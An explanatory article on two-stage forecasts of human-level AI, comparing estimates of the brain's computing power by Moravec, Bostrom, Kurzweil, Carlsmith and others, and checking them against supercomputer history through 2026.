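# Brain-scale hardware first, intelligent software later: the two-stage forecast of machine intelligence

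## What do these forecasts say, and what do they take for granted?

The two-stage forecast of machine intelligence is that engineers will first build a computer with the size or processing power of a human brain, and that the software to make it intelligent will follow some years later. The idea goes back at least to the early 1960s. Its best-known advocate is Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor of reading machines and speech-recognition systems.

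In *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence*, a magazine column of November 1992, Kurzweil (1992) predicted that a personal "neural computer", whose circuits imitate nerve cells, would match the brain's speed in about 20 years and its memory in about 27. He added that speed and memory "will not automatically result in human-level intelligence". He thought the organisation of these resources was at least as important as their quantity, and that the machine would still have to learn, as people do for a couple of decades before they are considered ready for most useful work. He did not predict when machines would achieve this organisation and learning.

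In *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (Scientific American, 2008), Kurzweil predicted that a $1,000 computer would at least match the brain's processing power by around 2020, and that people would have "largely mastered" the software of intelligence by 2029. He called processing power "necessary but not sufficient" and said the software was more important.

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had already seen the same gap. *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes at length a 1963 article in which Shannon estimated that the brain has about ten billion neurons and said that even with ten billion circuit elements, nobody would know how to connect them to simulate a brain. He was much less worried about the hardware, and had said in a 1961 panel discussion that it would probably be available if someone solved the theoretical problem of designing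 a brain-like computer in the next few years.

### Neurons, operations and Moore's law

A neuron is a nerve cell that receives signals from other neurons through connections called synapses. When the incoming signals are strong enough, it fires, sending a pulse to other neurons. Synapses differ in strength, and forecasters generally assume the brain stores what it has learned in those strengths. An artificial neural network is a loose mathematical imitation in which each unit adds up its inputs, weighted by adjustable numbers called parameters, and passes on a result. Forecasters therefore usually treat a parameter as the counterpart of a synapse.

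Computer engineers measure processing speed in FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers (FLOPs) that a machine completes in a second. Older texts use "calculations per second", "ops" or instructions per second. These units are not identical, but the forecasts discussed here work in powers of ten and mostly treat them as interchangeable. In 1992, Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ (20 million billion) calculations per second, based on 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second at each connection.

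The forecasts get their dates from Moore's law. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, noted in 1965 that the number of transistors on a chip of a given area was doubling every year, and in 1975 he predicted a doubling every two years from then on. Forecasters have used the name more loosely. Kurzweil's 1992 version had both speed and density doubling every 18 months. The philosopher Nick Bostrom complained that it was not clear exactly what the law stated, and in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) he proposed reading it as exponential growth in computing power per inflation-adjusted dollar. The forecasts need this reading because a brain-scale machine can come from buying more chips as well as from denser ones.

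With a brain figure, a present-day machine and a doubling time, the hardware date is a short calculation:

years to wait = doubling time × log₂(brain figure ÷ today's machine)

Bostrom started from the fastest supercomputer of December 1997, which ran at 1.5 × 10¹² ops. His lower figure for the brain, 10¹⁴ ops, was 67 times as much, or about six doublings. Six doublings take six years at one a year and nine years at one every 18 months, which is roughly how he arrived at a date between 2004 and 2008. In 1992, Kurzweil started from the Ricoh RN100, a special-purpose neural computer that handled 128 million connections a second and fell short of the brain by a factor of about 150 million. He reasoned that in a machine made of many simple parts working at once, the number of parts and the speed of each part both double every 18 months, so total power quadruples in that time. At that rate, power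 grows a thousandfold every seven and a half years, and a factor of 150 million takes about 20 years, which gave him a date of 2012.

The forecast date depends on the logarithm of the computing power required, so a large error in that estimate shifts the date relatively little. Bostrom noted that if the brain needed ten times as much computing as he had assumed, the upper end of his forecast would slip by only three to five years.

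Unlike hardware progress, software progress towards intelligence has no agreed unit, so nobody can count the doublings still to go. Bostrom expected neuroscience to reveal enough about the brain's basic principles in "something like fifteen years", which he called a wild guess. In a postscript of August 2000 he reported that hardware was running somewhat ahead of schedule and that software progress was "more difficult to quantify". A two-stage forecast therefore combines a hardware date extrapolated from a measured trend with a software date based on judgement.

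### Hardware, software and training

Hardware here means the physical computer's processing speed, its memory and the communication between its parts. In a short note, *A real-time simulation of the human brain* (2004), Steve Furber, a computer engineer at the University of Manchester, estimated how much of each a real-time model of the brain would need. He imagined about 100,000 linked computers, each modelling a million neurons and exchanging around a gigabit of data a second with the rest.

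Software has to cover everything else, including the algorithms, the architecture (how the units of a network are connected before any learning) and whatever the network then learns. Bostrom similarly thought that, besides fast hardware, a brain-like machine would need suitable learning rules, an adequate starting architecture and a rich supply of sensory input. He thought that cameras and microphones could already provide the input and that the brain might use as few as two or three learning rules, but he was more worried about the architecture.

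Learning involves both hardware and software, so it is hard to place in this division. Training produces software by adjusting a network's parameters, usually with very many examples. But it also takes hardware time, measured by the total number of calculations, whereas FLOP/s is a rate. A brain that runs at Kurzweil's 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second and learns for 20 years performs about 10²⁵ calculations before it is ready for work. Kurzweil, Bostrom and Furber all estimated the rate, but none of them worked out the total, although Kurzweil mentioned the couple of decades of learning in the same column as the rate. A computer that only matches the brain's speed would also need 20 years to complete the same training. Its owners could shorten that time by using a faster machine or finding a method that learns from less.

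### How many neurons, how many synapses

Early forecasts often use the figure of ten billion (10¹⁰) neurons. Shannon gave it for the whole brain, but the British mathematician I. J. Good gave it for the cerebral cortex alone, the folded outer layer that handles much of perception, language and reasoning. Good used the figure in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962) to estimate the cost of an intelligent machine.

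Modern counts put the whole brain well above ten billion neurons. The review *The uniqueness of the human brain* gives an average of 86 billion, of which 16 billion, or 19%, are in the cortex. Azevedo and colleagues obtained the total from the brains of four men who had died between the ages of 50 and 71. They used the isotropic fractionator, a method in which researchers break tissue down into a suspension of cell nuclei, then stain and count a sample. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* reports the average as 86.1 billion, give or take 8.1 billion.

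That figure comes from only four brains. In *Eighty-six billion and counting* (2024), the mathematician Alain Goriely compared the available studies and concluded that nobody can properly justify the current estimates. He puts the plausible range at 61 to 99 billion. Counts of the cortex vary even more. *The uniqueness of the human brain* compares three studies, which found averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion neurons, and in each study some people had at least twice as many as others. Good's ten billion for the cortex is therefore at the low end but still defensible, while Shannon's ten billion for the whole brain is too small by a factor of six to ten.

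Later forecasters rounded the number of neurons in the whole brain to 100 billion (10¹¹), which is close enough for their purposes. They differed more over synapses. Kurzweil assumed 1,000 connections per neuron, Bostrom 5,000 and Furber 10,000, which gives totals of 10¹⁴, 5 × 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵. These are round averages, and the tenfold spread between them produces a tenfold spread in any estimate of memory or speed based on them.

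### Three things "as complex as a brain" can mean

A forecast that a machine will equal the brain by some year is incomplete until it names the measure. Forecasters have used three.

In one sense, brain-scale hardware has as many units and connections as the brain. This mainly requires memory, because the machine must store the strength of every connection. Furber allowed one byte per synapse, or 10¹⁵ bytes in all, which cost $100 million at 2004 prices.

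Another is speed, meaning as many operations per second as the brain. A computer could store a brain-sized network but run it at a thousandth of the natural pace, in which case it would need almost 17 minutes to work through one second of activity. A fast processor with little memory could match the brain's rate of calculation, but on a far smaller network. Forecasters disagreed about whether speed or memory would come first. In 1992, Kurzweil predicted that speed would arrive in 2012 and memory in 2019. By Furber's prices, a research budget could already cover the memory, but the processors would cost about $1 billion even if he assumed chips ten times as fast, which he expected within a decade. Bostrom also considered speed the bottleneck.

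The most demanding meaning is a working copy, a machine that does what a brain does by working the way the brain works. This takes knowledge of the brain as well as computing capacity. Furber wrote that scientists did not know how each neuron behaved and how it connected to the others, and that modelling the brain would be a formidable computing challenge even if they did. Kurzweil distinguished two grades of copying. In the easier one, researchers scan parts of a brain to learn the overall pattern of connections in each region, then design artificial networks along similar lines. In the harder one, which is brain emulation in the strict sense, they map a particular person's brain down to the synapses and recreate it, including the person's memories.

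Copying the brain in fine detail also requires faster hardware. In May 2005 the Brain Mind Institute in Lausanne and IBM launched the Blue Brain project to simulate a column of 10,000 cortical neurons with their branching shapes and ion channels. Bostrom calculated that simulating the whole brain at that level of detail in real time would take about 2 × 10¹⁹ ops. The fastest supercomputer of October 2005 ran at 2.6 × 10¹⁴ ops, which already met his own lower estimate for the brain but was 16 doublings short of the Blue Brain figure. At the doubling times he had used before, closing that gap would take until somewhere between 2022 and 2030. The same trend line therefore gives hardware dates about two decades apart, depending on the level of detail the machine has to match.

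A working copy of a brain would also include its software, because reproducing the connections and their strengths reproduces the architecture and the learning. That would leave no second stage, so the two-stage forecast makes sense only if "brain-scale" refers to size or speed.

### The argument in two premises

In *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg (2010) broke the forecast into two premises and a conclusion. They found versions of this argument in the work of the roboticist Hans Moravec, the mathematician Ray Solomonoff and the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. The hardware premise is that continued exponential improvement will deliver inexpensive processing power greater than the brain's within the next several decades. The software premise is that if such power were inexpensive, people would probably develop software with broadly human-level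 abilities within two decades of that. The conclusion is that human-level AI will probably exist before 2060.

Sandberg (2010) gave looser numbers in *Why early singularities are softer*, a blog post on the talk that presented the paper, for example cheap brain-level processors by 2040 and human-level AI within 30 years of that. The structure is the same, in that the argument fixes only the order of events and a limit on the gap between them.

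The word "inexpensive" matters in the hardware premise. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, priced a machine equivalent to one human brain at about $10 million that year, and expected $100 million to buy 10,000 of them by 2025, or $10,000 each. That is a thousandfold fall in price over 40 years, with computing power per dollar doubling every four years. By his estimate, brain-scale hardware could already be bought in 1985, and the open question was when ordinary research groups could afford it.

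The hardware premise holds only if three conditions are met. First, the estimate of the brain's processing power has to be about right, and the methods behind these estimates differ a good deal. Second, computing per dollar has to keep growing long enough to close the gap. Bostrom trusted Moore's law for only about 15 years, after which he wanted to look directly at what physics allows. Kurzweil expected the law to run its course around 2019 but was confident that stacked circuits, carbon nanotubes and other technologies would continue the trend. Third, AI researchers need access to the machines. The best supercomputers go to other work first, and Bostrom allowed up to ten more years before researchers in general AI could use one of brain scale.

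The software premise needs a different kind of argument, one that explains why cheap computing should lead to intelligent programs at all. One possible reason is that a lack of computing power had held AI back. Bostrom explained AI's stagnation in the 1970s and 1980s this way. He argued that the machines of the time had about the computing power of an insect and achieved roughly insect-level intelligence, so the failure showed little about what better machines could do. Kurzweil believed that some fields, including speech recognition, already had adequate algorithms and needed only faster computers. Another possible reason is that more computing power helps people discover the software. Sandberg mentioned larger datasets, programs that evolve new algorithms, and the growing number of clever people the computer industry draws into the subject. Kurzweil relied most on brain scanning, which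 he expected to improve along with the computers that process the images.

The premise also requires one of these mechanisms to produce intelligent software within a fixed period. According to Sandberg, critics usually attack this requirement, and he named the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and the philosopher David Chalmers. They object that people could have superb hardware without knowing how to run an intelligent program on it. Someone could therefore accept every figure in the hardware premise and still expect the software to take a century.

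If the software arrives long after the hardware has become cheap, there will be far more computing power available than one human-level program needs, and the program's owners can run thousands of copies or run one very fast. Writers on AI call this a hardware overhang. Shulman and Sandberg concluded that anyone who is pessimistic about software should expect human-level AI to arrive late and have abrupt effects, whereas if it arrives early, on machines that can barely run it, its effects would unfold only as fast as people can add hardware.

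Forecasters still extrapolate computing power, though they now usually also count the computing used for training. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, describes models that project from processing power, hardware investment and the capacity used to train AI systems. The models' central estimates fall in the 2030s.

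### The forecasts side by side

Good comes first, although he never split his forecast into hardware and software stages as later writers did. In 1962 he guessed that an intelligent machine, educated much like a child and able to design its own successor, would exist by 1978 and cost around $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. He used his count of cortical neurons to estimate the cost but not the date. In *Some future social repercussions of computers* (Good, 1970), he moved the date for what he called an ultra-intelligent machine to "c. 1994 ± 10".

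| Year | Author | Brain figure | Hardware date | Software date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962, revised 1970 | Good | 10¹⁰ neurons in the cortex (1962) | no separate date | 1978, later c. 1994 ± 10, for the complete machine |
| 1992 | Kurzweil | 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second; 10¹⁴ stored values | 2012 for speed, 2019 for memory | none |
| 1998 | Bostrom | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ ops | 2004–2008 for the lower figure, 2015–2024 for the upper | about 2012 for the neuroscience it requires |
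| 2004 | Furber | 10¹⁵ synapses; 10¹⁷ instructions per second | none; costs projected 10 to 20 years ahead | none |
| 2008 | Kurzweil, in Scientific American | 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second | around 2020 | 2029 |

The hardware dates in the table refer to different kinds of machine. Kurzweil's 2012 is for a specialized neural personal computer, and his 2020 is for whatever computer $1,000 will buy. Bostrom's dates are for when the world's best supercomputer would reach brain scale. Furber estimated the cost of a national-scale research project but gave no date.

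Only the 2008 row is a full two-stage forecast, with dates for both stages, nine years apart. Bostrom's row doesn't settle whether the hardware or the neuroscience comes first. If the brain needs only 10¹⁴ ops, the hardware arrives four to eight years before the neuroscience. If it needs 10¹⁷, the neuroscience is ready in 2012, before the hardware.

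## How much computing does a human brain do?

Bostrom put the brain's computing at between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations per second. He got the upper figure by counting the signals that pass through the brain's synapses. He took the lower figure from a calculation by Moravec, who started with the computing needed to do the job of a small piece of nerve tissue, a job engineers already knew how to program, and scaled that amount up to the whole brain. Most later estimates are variations on one of these two methods.

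### Counting signals at synapses

A synapse count multiplies the number of neurons by the synapses on each, then by the signals per second at each synapse, then by the operations a computer needs to handle one signal. Kurzweil's 1992 figure of 2 × 10¹⁶ came from a count of this kind, with 200 signals per second at each of 10¹⁴ connections and one calculation per signal. He applied no discount for idle parts, because he took every neuron and every connection to be working at the same time. Bostrom assumed more synapses, a lower rate and more information in each signal:

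10¹¹ neurons × 5 × 10³ synapses × 100 per second × 5 bits = 2.5 × 10¹⁷ bits per second

He treated each bit as one operation and rounded the result to 10¹⁷. He added that the true value could not be much higher but might be much lower.

The signalling rate is the least reliable number in both calculations. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a review for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2020) settled on an average of 0.1 to 1 pulses, or spikes, per second for each neuron. Neurons can exceed 100 spikes per second at their peak, but recordings from living animals mostly show averages between 0.01 and 10, and even these may be too high because electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells. The brain's energy use also suggests a low average. Lennie (2003), the source Carlsmith relied on most here, calculated that an average of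 only 1.8 spikes per second would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes.

At one spike per second, Kurzweil's calculation gives 10¹⁴ and Bostrom's gives 2.5 × 10¹⁵. Kurzweil did not make this correction. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), his 2005 book put the total for all living people at 10²⁶ computations per second, which is still about 10¹⁶ per person.

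### Scaling up from the retina

The retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, processes images before sending them on to the brain. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, used it as a conversion rate between nerve tissue and computing, because robot-vision programs already did similar work. The retina's output leaves through about a million nerve fibres, each of which reports edges or movement in one patch of the image, and it handles about ten images per second. A program needs about 100 instructions to make one such detection:

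100 instructions × 10⁶ detections × 10 images per second = 10⁹ instructions per second

The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so Moravec multiplied by 10⁵ and arrived at 10¹⁴ for the whole brain.

Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue, the computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, worked at the equivalent of 3 × 10¹² instructions per second, one-thirtieth of that estimate. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov's brain applied its computing power to chess with only one-thirtieth efficiency, which would make the two players about equal. He had no separate evidence for that fraction, so the comparison adds little support for his estimate.

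Sandberg raised a more serious doubt in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson and others, 1998). The retina is flat, highly optimized and regular, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that may have much more computing power. Sandberg also wanted to scale by neuron count, and the brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina. He concluded that Moravec's figure might be too low, but this was a slip, since his multiplier is smaller than Moravec's and gives a lower answer of 10¹² to 10¹³. Moravec recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that he had scaled by neuron count himself in the 1980s and got 10¹³.

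Moravec replied that volume was the better guide, because evolution can make two small neurons as easily as one neuron twice the size. He accepted that the retina was not typical and said that his estimate could be wrong in either direction. Sandberg instead counted the links between columns of about 100 cortical neurons, much as others had counted synapses. His result was 10¹⁶, but he assumed 100 spikes per second, so it has the same weakness as the older counts.

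A larger uncertainty is how much the retina does. Carlsmith, in his shorter *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), pointed out that the retina also anticipates motion, adapts to different lighting and signals when an expected stimulus is missing. Artificial networks that predict its output more fully seem to need 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, at least 10,000 times Moravec's 10⁹. The brain is 10³ to 10⁶ times as large as the retina, depending on whether one compares mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use. Scaling up Moravec's retina figure gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ for the whole brain, and scaling up the network figures gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰. Carlsmith gave the higher range little weight because these networks may use far more operations than the task requires.

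### Redundancy and the factor of a thousand

Bostrom's upper figure works out to a million operations per second for each of the brain's 10¹¹ neurons, and Moravec's works out to a thousand. Moravec admitted that a thousand was probably too few to simulate a real neuron, but he had in mind very efficient programs that would imitate the combined output of about a thousand neurons at a time.

A full synapse count assumes that every signal matters and the computer has to reproduce it, while Moravec's method assumes that much of the activity inside a group of neurons is redundant, either duplicated effort or a roundabout way of getting a simple result. Bostrom found evidence for redundancy in the fact that large pools of neurons often have to fire together for their signal to stand out from the noise. He also expected the cortex to be at least as redundant as the retina, since evolution has probably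 optimized a basic task like edge detection more thoroughly than higher thought.

Programmers can write a compact substitute for a thousand neurons only if they know what those neurons compute. They knew this for edge detection, but not for most of the cortex. Bostrom hoped that the knowledge would be available by 2004 to 2008, though he noted that if researchers could get it only by building a whole brain first, the saving would come after human-level AI existed. The hardware figure in a two-stage forecast is therefore partly a software estimate, because people need more computing to copy the brain when they understand less about how it works.

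### Carlsmith's four methods

Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods. He put the most weight on the mechanistic method, a more careful synapse count. With 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each receiving 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ spikes arrive at synapses every second. At the low end, he allowed one FLOP per spike, because a spike mainly raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by an amount that depends on the synapse's strength, and a computer can model that with one addition. At the high end, he allowed 100 FLOPs per spike to cover complications such as how each signal builds up and fades. This gave a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

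The computer also has to work out when each neuron fires, and the same range allows 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron for this. The upper end is enough to run the Hodgkin–Huxley model, a set of equations for the electric currents through a neuron's membrane. Carlsmith expected many computational neuroscientists to consider that more detail than necessary. He was less sure how much computing learning would take, since synapses change strength during it. Other forms of signalling, such as chemicals that diffuse through the tissue, seemed to him too slow or imprecise to add much.

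The functional method is Moravec's approach applied more widely. Carlsmith used it on the visual cortex, which receives the retina's output. An artificial network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories needs about 10⁹ FLOPs per image, or 10¹⁰ FLOP/s at the ten images per second that people can recognize. In his middle case, he assumed that this kind of task uses 1% of the visual cortex, or 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain, and that fully human performance would need 100 times as much computing as the network. Scaling up to the whole brain gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. He called these assumptions "very made-up", and his low and high cases range from 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

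The limit method uses physics to estimate an upper bound on the computing needed to match the brain. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, and ordinary FLOPs erase bits. A perfectly efficient computer running on the brain's 20 watts could therefore perform at most about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. A computer might need more than this to match the brain, because the brain may compute in ways that erase fewer bits. But several of the experts were confident that the true requirement was far lower.

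The communication method compares how much information brains and computers can move. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, used it to estimate 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Paul Christiano, an adviser to Open Philanthropy, thought the brain's communication capacity was no better than that of a single graphics processor, which would suggest 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or less. Carlsmith had not checked either calculation.

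Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to do everything the brain does, given the right software. He gave a less than 10% chance that it takes more than 10²¹ FLOP/s. His 10¹⁵ figure is ten times Moravec's and one-twentieth of Kurzweil's. He cautioned that he was not a neuroscientist, and that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low figures.

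Carlsmith was also careful to say "enough". He compared the problem to planning a bridge across a river with only one existing bridge to study. Counting the bricks in that bridge shows how many are enough, but a better design might use fewer. If the existing bridge is made of steel, it has no clear equivalent in bricks. For the same reason, he avoided giving a single FLOP/s figure "equivalent" to the brain.

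### Memory

Estimates of memory vary less. Kurzweil counted 10¹⁴ stored values, one for each connection. Moravec assumed the same number of synapses and allowed one byte for each, for a total of 10¹⁴ bytes, or 100 terabytes. Furber's estimate of 10¹⁵ bytes is higher only because he assumed ten times as many synapses. One byte (eight bits) per synapse is probably generous, since most of the studies Carlsmith collected estimated that a synapse stores about five bits or fewer.

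Carlsmith's lower firing rates reduce the processing speed needed relative to memory. Bostrom expected speed to be the bottleneck because, at 100 signals per second, a computer would have to process each stored byte 100 times a second. At Carlsmith's rates it would do so once a second or less, so a machine could have enough processing power long before it had enough memory. Similarly, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, found that the main hardware limits on simulations at the scale of mammal brains are now memory capacity and the speed of communication between processors, neither of which is included in an estimate in FLOP/s alone.

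### Emulation at rising levels of detail

All of these figures are for a machine that matches the brain's abilities by any means, not for an emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues define an emulation as a model that reproduces the brain's internal causes and effects at a chosen level of detail, and a simulation as a model that matches only the brain's outputs. In their example, a language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer's style very well, but would probably make something up if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary. A true emulation of the writer's brain would either retrieve the memory or report that it had none.

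Sandberg and Bostrom published computing estimates for a series of levels in 2008, in a roadmap for whole brain emulation. Carlsmith reports these figures from it:

| What the emulation tracks | FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| Populations of neurons, in a simplified network | 10¹⁵ |
| Individual spiking neurons | 10¹⁸ |
| The metabolome, the small molecules involved in each cell's chemistry | 10²⁵ |
| The states of protein complexes | 10²⁷ |
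| The random behaviour of single molecules | 10⁴³ |

Participants in an informal poll at a workshop on the subject generally agreed that the necessary level of detail lay between spiking neurons and the metabolome. The computing required at those two levels differs by a factor of ten million, and people who attend such a workshop are not a representative sample of neuroscientists. Carlsmith also considered the figures very rough.

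Researchers have not narrowed the range much since. Zanichelli and colleagues still describe the choice of which biological details to include as a central, unresolved question. For example, it is unclear how much an emulation needs to model the glial cells that surround neurons, or the chemicals that adjust the activity of whole brain regions.

The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and scientists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Yet in 2020 Carlsmith knew of no simulated worm that behaved like a real one across a wide range of situations. Zanichelli and colleagues propose studying small animals like this one, recording the wiring, activity and molecules of each animal and testing which details a model can leave out.

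### How complex is a single neuron?

Carlsmith's low estimate treats a neuron as a device that adds up its inputs and fires when the total is high enough. Many neuroscientists object that this ignores the dendrites, the branching fibres that receive most of a neuron's inputs. Dendrites can produce local spikes, so the effect of a signal may depend on which other signals arrive nearby at about the same time. Kurzweil made some allowance for this in his 2005 book by assuming 1,000 calculations for each signal at a synapse. This gave him an upper bound of 10¹⁹ calculations per second for a simulation detailed enough to reproduce someone's personality.

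Beniaguev and colleagues (2020) tested the idea by training an artificial network to predict how a detailed computer model of a cortical neuron would respond to random inputs. Carlsmith reports that their network had seven layers of 128 channels each and predicted the neuron's output to the millisecond. It accounted for 94.6% of the variation in voltage and scored 0.991 at predicting spikes, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If every neuron in the brain needed a network like this, the total could be about 10²¹ FLOP/s.

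The machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers had reached almost the same number by a different method in a 2015 blog post. He criticized Kurzweil for counting only spikes and synapses, and argued that dendritic spikes make a single neuron comparable to a small convolutional network. Such networks, which image-recognition programs use, pass small grids of weights, called filters, over their input.

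Dettmers concentrated on the cerebellum, the region at the back of the head that contains most of the brain's neurons. He gave each of its 50 billion small granule cells a filter of 3 × 4 × 5 weights, for three branches on each of four dendrites over five time steps. He gave each of its 100 million much larger Purkinje cells a filter of 10 × 1,000 × 5. His total for the brain was 1.075 × 10²¹ FLOPS. He called this a lower bound because it left out the proteins and genes that also affect how neurons respond.

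There are good reasons to doubt that the brain needs this much computing. The network Beniaguev and colleagues trained does enough computing to predict their neuron model, but a smaller network might also do. Ujfalussy and colleagues (2018) predicted the voltage of a different cortical neuron model with over 90% accuracy using only one nonlinear step for the whole dendritic tree.

Even simpler models, which add up inputs and fire at a threshold, need only about 5,000 to 13,000 FLOP/s per neuron. One of them predicted 60% of the spikes of a cortical pyramidal cell in the laboratory and 82% of those of another type of neuron. But such tests often inject current directly into the cell body, bypassing the dendrites, so they can't show how much the dendrites matter.

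Predictive scores are also hard to interpret. Carlsmith compared them to scores for predicting a conversation from the usual sounds, changes in volume and turns between speakers. Someone could do that fairly well without being able to produce a meaningful sentence. Until researchers know what a neuron contributes to a task, they can't tell whether the spikes a model misses are noise or the important part.

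Energy is another problem for Dettmers's estimate, which he meant as a minimum. The estimate is about one-seventh of what a perfectly efficient computer could do on the brain's power supply, but Laughlin and colleagues (1998) estimated that real neurons and synapses use 10⁵ to 10⁸ times the thermodynamic minimum. The brain could reach Dettmers's figure only with operations that use much less energy than ordinary FLOPs, and counting those as FLOPs would exaggerate how much computing it does. He also wrote that most neurons cycle through receiving inputs and firing 50 to 1,000 times per second, far above the average that Lennie's energy calculation allows.

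### Copying the function without the mechanism

A more general reply to the high estimates is that a machine can do the brain's work without copying its methods. Moravec gave this answer to Sandberg in the 1998 commentary, writing that "it is the final computation that matters, not the fuss in doing it." Carlsmith argues that whatever happens inside a neuron can affect behaviour only by changing the signals it sends to other cells, so a model that gets those signals right can leave out the chemistry that produces them.

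Carlsmith gave several reasons to think that even this would be more than necessary. Neurons are noisy and often duplicate one another's activity. Evolution also had to work with slow components, limited energy and limited space in the skull, and could never redesign the brain from scratch. Applying the same method to an ordinary computer, by adding up the activity of its smallest parts, would overestimate what it can do.

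Dettmers rejected this reasoning. Brains use a lot of energy, so he expected evolution to have optimized them heavily, and he thought it naive to suppose that engineers could do the same work with much less computing. He accepted that there was some truth in the familiar comparison with aeroplanes, which fly well without copying the complicated flight of birds, but wrote that it is hard to know what to copy and what to leave out. He also complained that nobody could disprove a promise of better algorithms in advance.

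His evolutionary argument is weaker than it looks, because evolution favored brains that use few calories, and a design that does this with slow, noisy cells need not be the one that takes the fewest FLOPs on a chip. His point about which parts of the brain can be simplified is stronger. Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated 6502, a simple microprocessor that engineers understand completely. They could observe and change anything in it, yet the methods did not reveal how its processing was organized. If those methods fail on a simple chip, they may not be enough for engineers to work out which parts of the brain they can safely simplify.

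### What this does to a forecast date

Moravec's and Bostrom's estimates differ by a factor of 1,000, or about ten doublings. At one doubling every 18 months, that difference moves the forecast date for brain-scale hardware by 15 years. The table applies the same rule to the main estimates, with Carlsmith's central figure as the starting point.

| Estimate | Operations per second | Change in hardware date |
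|---|---|---|
| Moravec, from the retina | 10¹⁴ | 5 years earlier |
| Carlsmith, central figure | 10¹⁵ | none |
| Kurzweil, 1992 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 6 to 7 years later |
| Bostrom, upper figure | 10¹⁷ | 10 years later |
| Emulation of spiking neurons | 10¹⁸ | 15 years later |
| Dettmers | 10²¹ | 30 years later |
| Emulation of the metabolome | 10²⁵ | 50 years later |
| Emulation of single molecules | 10⁴³ | 140 years later |

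Without Dettmers's, the estimates for abilities alone span 15 years, a tolerable range for a forecast several decades ahead. The dates for detailed emulation are much less meaningful because they depend on Moore's law continuing far longer than any of the forecasters trusted it to.

An error of this size can also reverse the order of the two stages. In Kurzweil's 2008 forecast, computing power per dollar doubles six times in the nine years between the stages, a 64-fold increase. If the brain needs more than 64 times his figure, or about 1.3 × 10¹⁸ calculations per second, a $1,000 computer would match it only after his date for the software. That threshold is close to the estimate for emulating individual spiking neurons. If Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ is right, the hardware would have arrived around 2013 or 2014 on the same trend, instead of 2020, and the wait for software would be more than 15 years.

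## Did the hardware arrive when it was forecast?

The largest supercomputers reached brain-scale speed on time, but the brain-scale $1,000 computer is late. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy 10¹⁶ operations per second by around 2020. A good graphics card of that year fell short by a factor of more than 200 in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic.

### The largest machines

The TOP500 project has ranked the world's fastest supercomputers twice a year since 1993, using their speed on a benchmark called High Performance Linpack (HPL). Each machine solves a huge set of linear equations in 64-bit numbers, which are accurate to about 16 decimal digits. The table shows when a listed machine first passed each power of ten.

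| Operations per second | Whose brain estimate | First machine | List | Forecast for the largest machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | Moravec; Bostrom's lower figure | Blue Gene/L | June 2005 | Bostrom: 2004–2008 |
| 10¹⁵ | Carlsmith's central figure | Roadrunner | June 2008 | none |
| 10¹⁶ | Kurzweil, 2005 | K computer | November 2011 | Kurzweil: early 2010s |
| 10¹⁷ | Bostrom's upper figure | Summit | June 2018 | Bostrom: 2015–2024 |
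| 10¹⁸ | Emulation of spiking neurons | Frontier | June 2022 | none |

Both of Bostrom's forecasts were right. Between his starting point in December 1997 and the Summit supercomputer in June 2018, supercomputer speed doubled about every 15 months, within the range he had assumed.

The steps in between were less regular. Bostrom reported in 2000 that IBM was building Blue Gene, which would exceed 10¹⁵ operations per second by around 2005. By October 2005, Blue Gene/L had reached about a quarter of that speed. IBM's Roadrunner passed 10¹⁵ in 2008, reaching 1.026 × 10¹⁵ according to the blogger Cameron Reilly. Furber had been closer in late 2004, when he wrote that supercomputer builders were aiming for 10¹⁵ within five years.

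Growth has since slowed. TOP500's *June 2026* (2026) lists a new Chinese machine, LineShine, in first place at 2.198 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. That is 18 times the speed of Summit eight years earlier, or one doubling every 23 months. Simulating a whole brain at the Blue Brain project's level of detail needs a machine nine times faster than LineShine. At the recent pace, that machine would arrive in about 2032, slightly later than Bostrom's doubling times implied.

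The date for 10¹⁸ may be too late, because the list includes only machines whose owners submit results. The trade publication insideHPC noted in *TOP500* (2025) that China was known to have several unlisted machines of this class.

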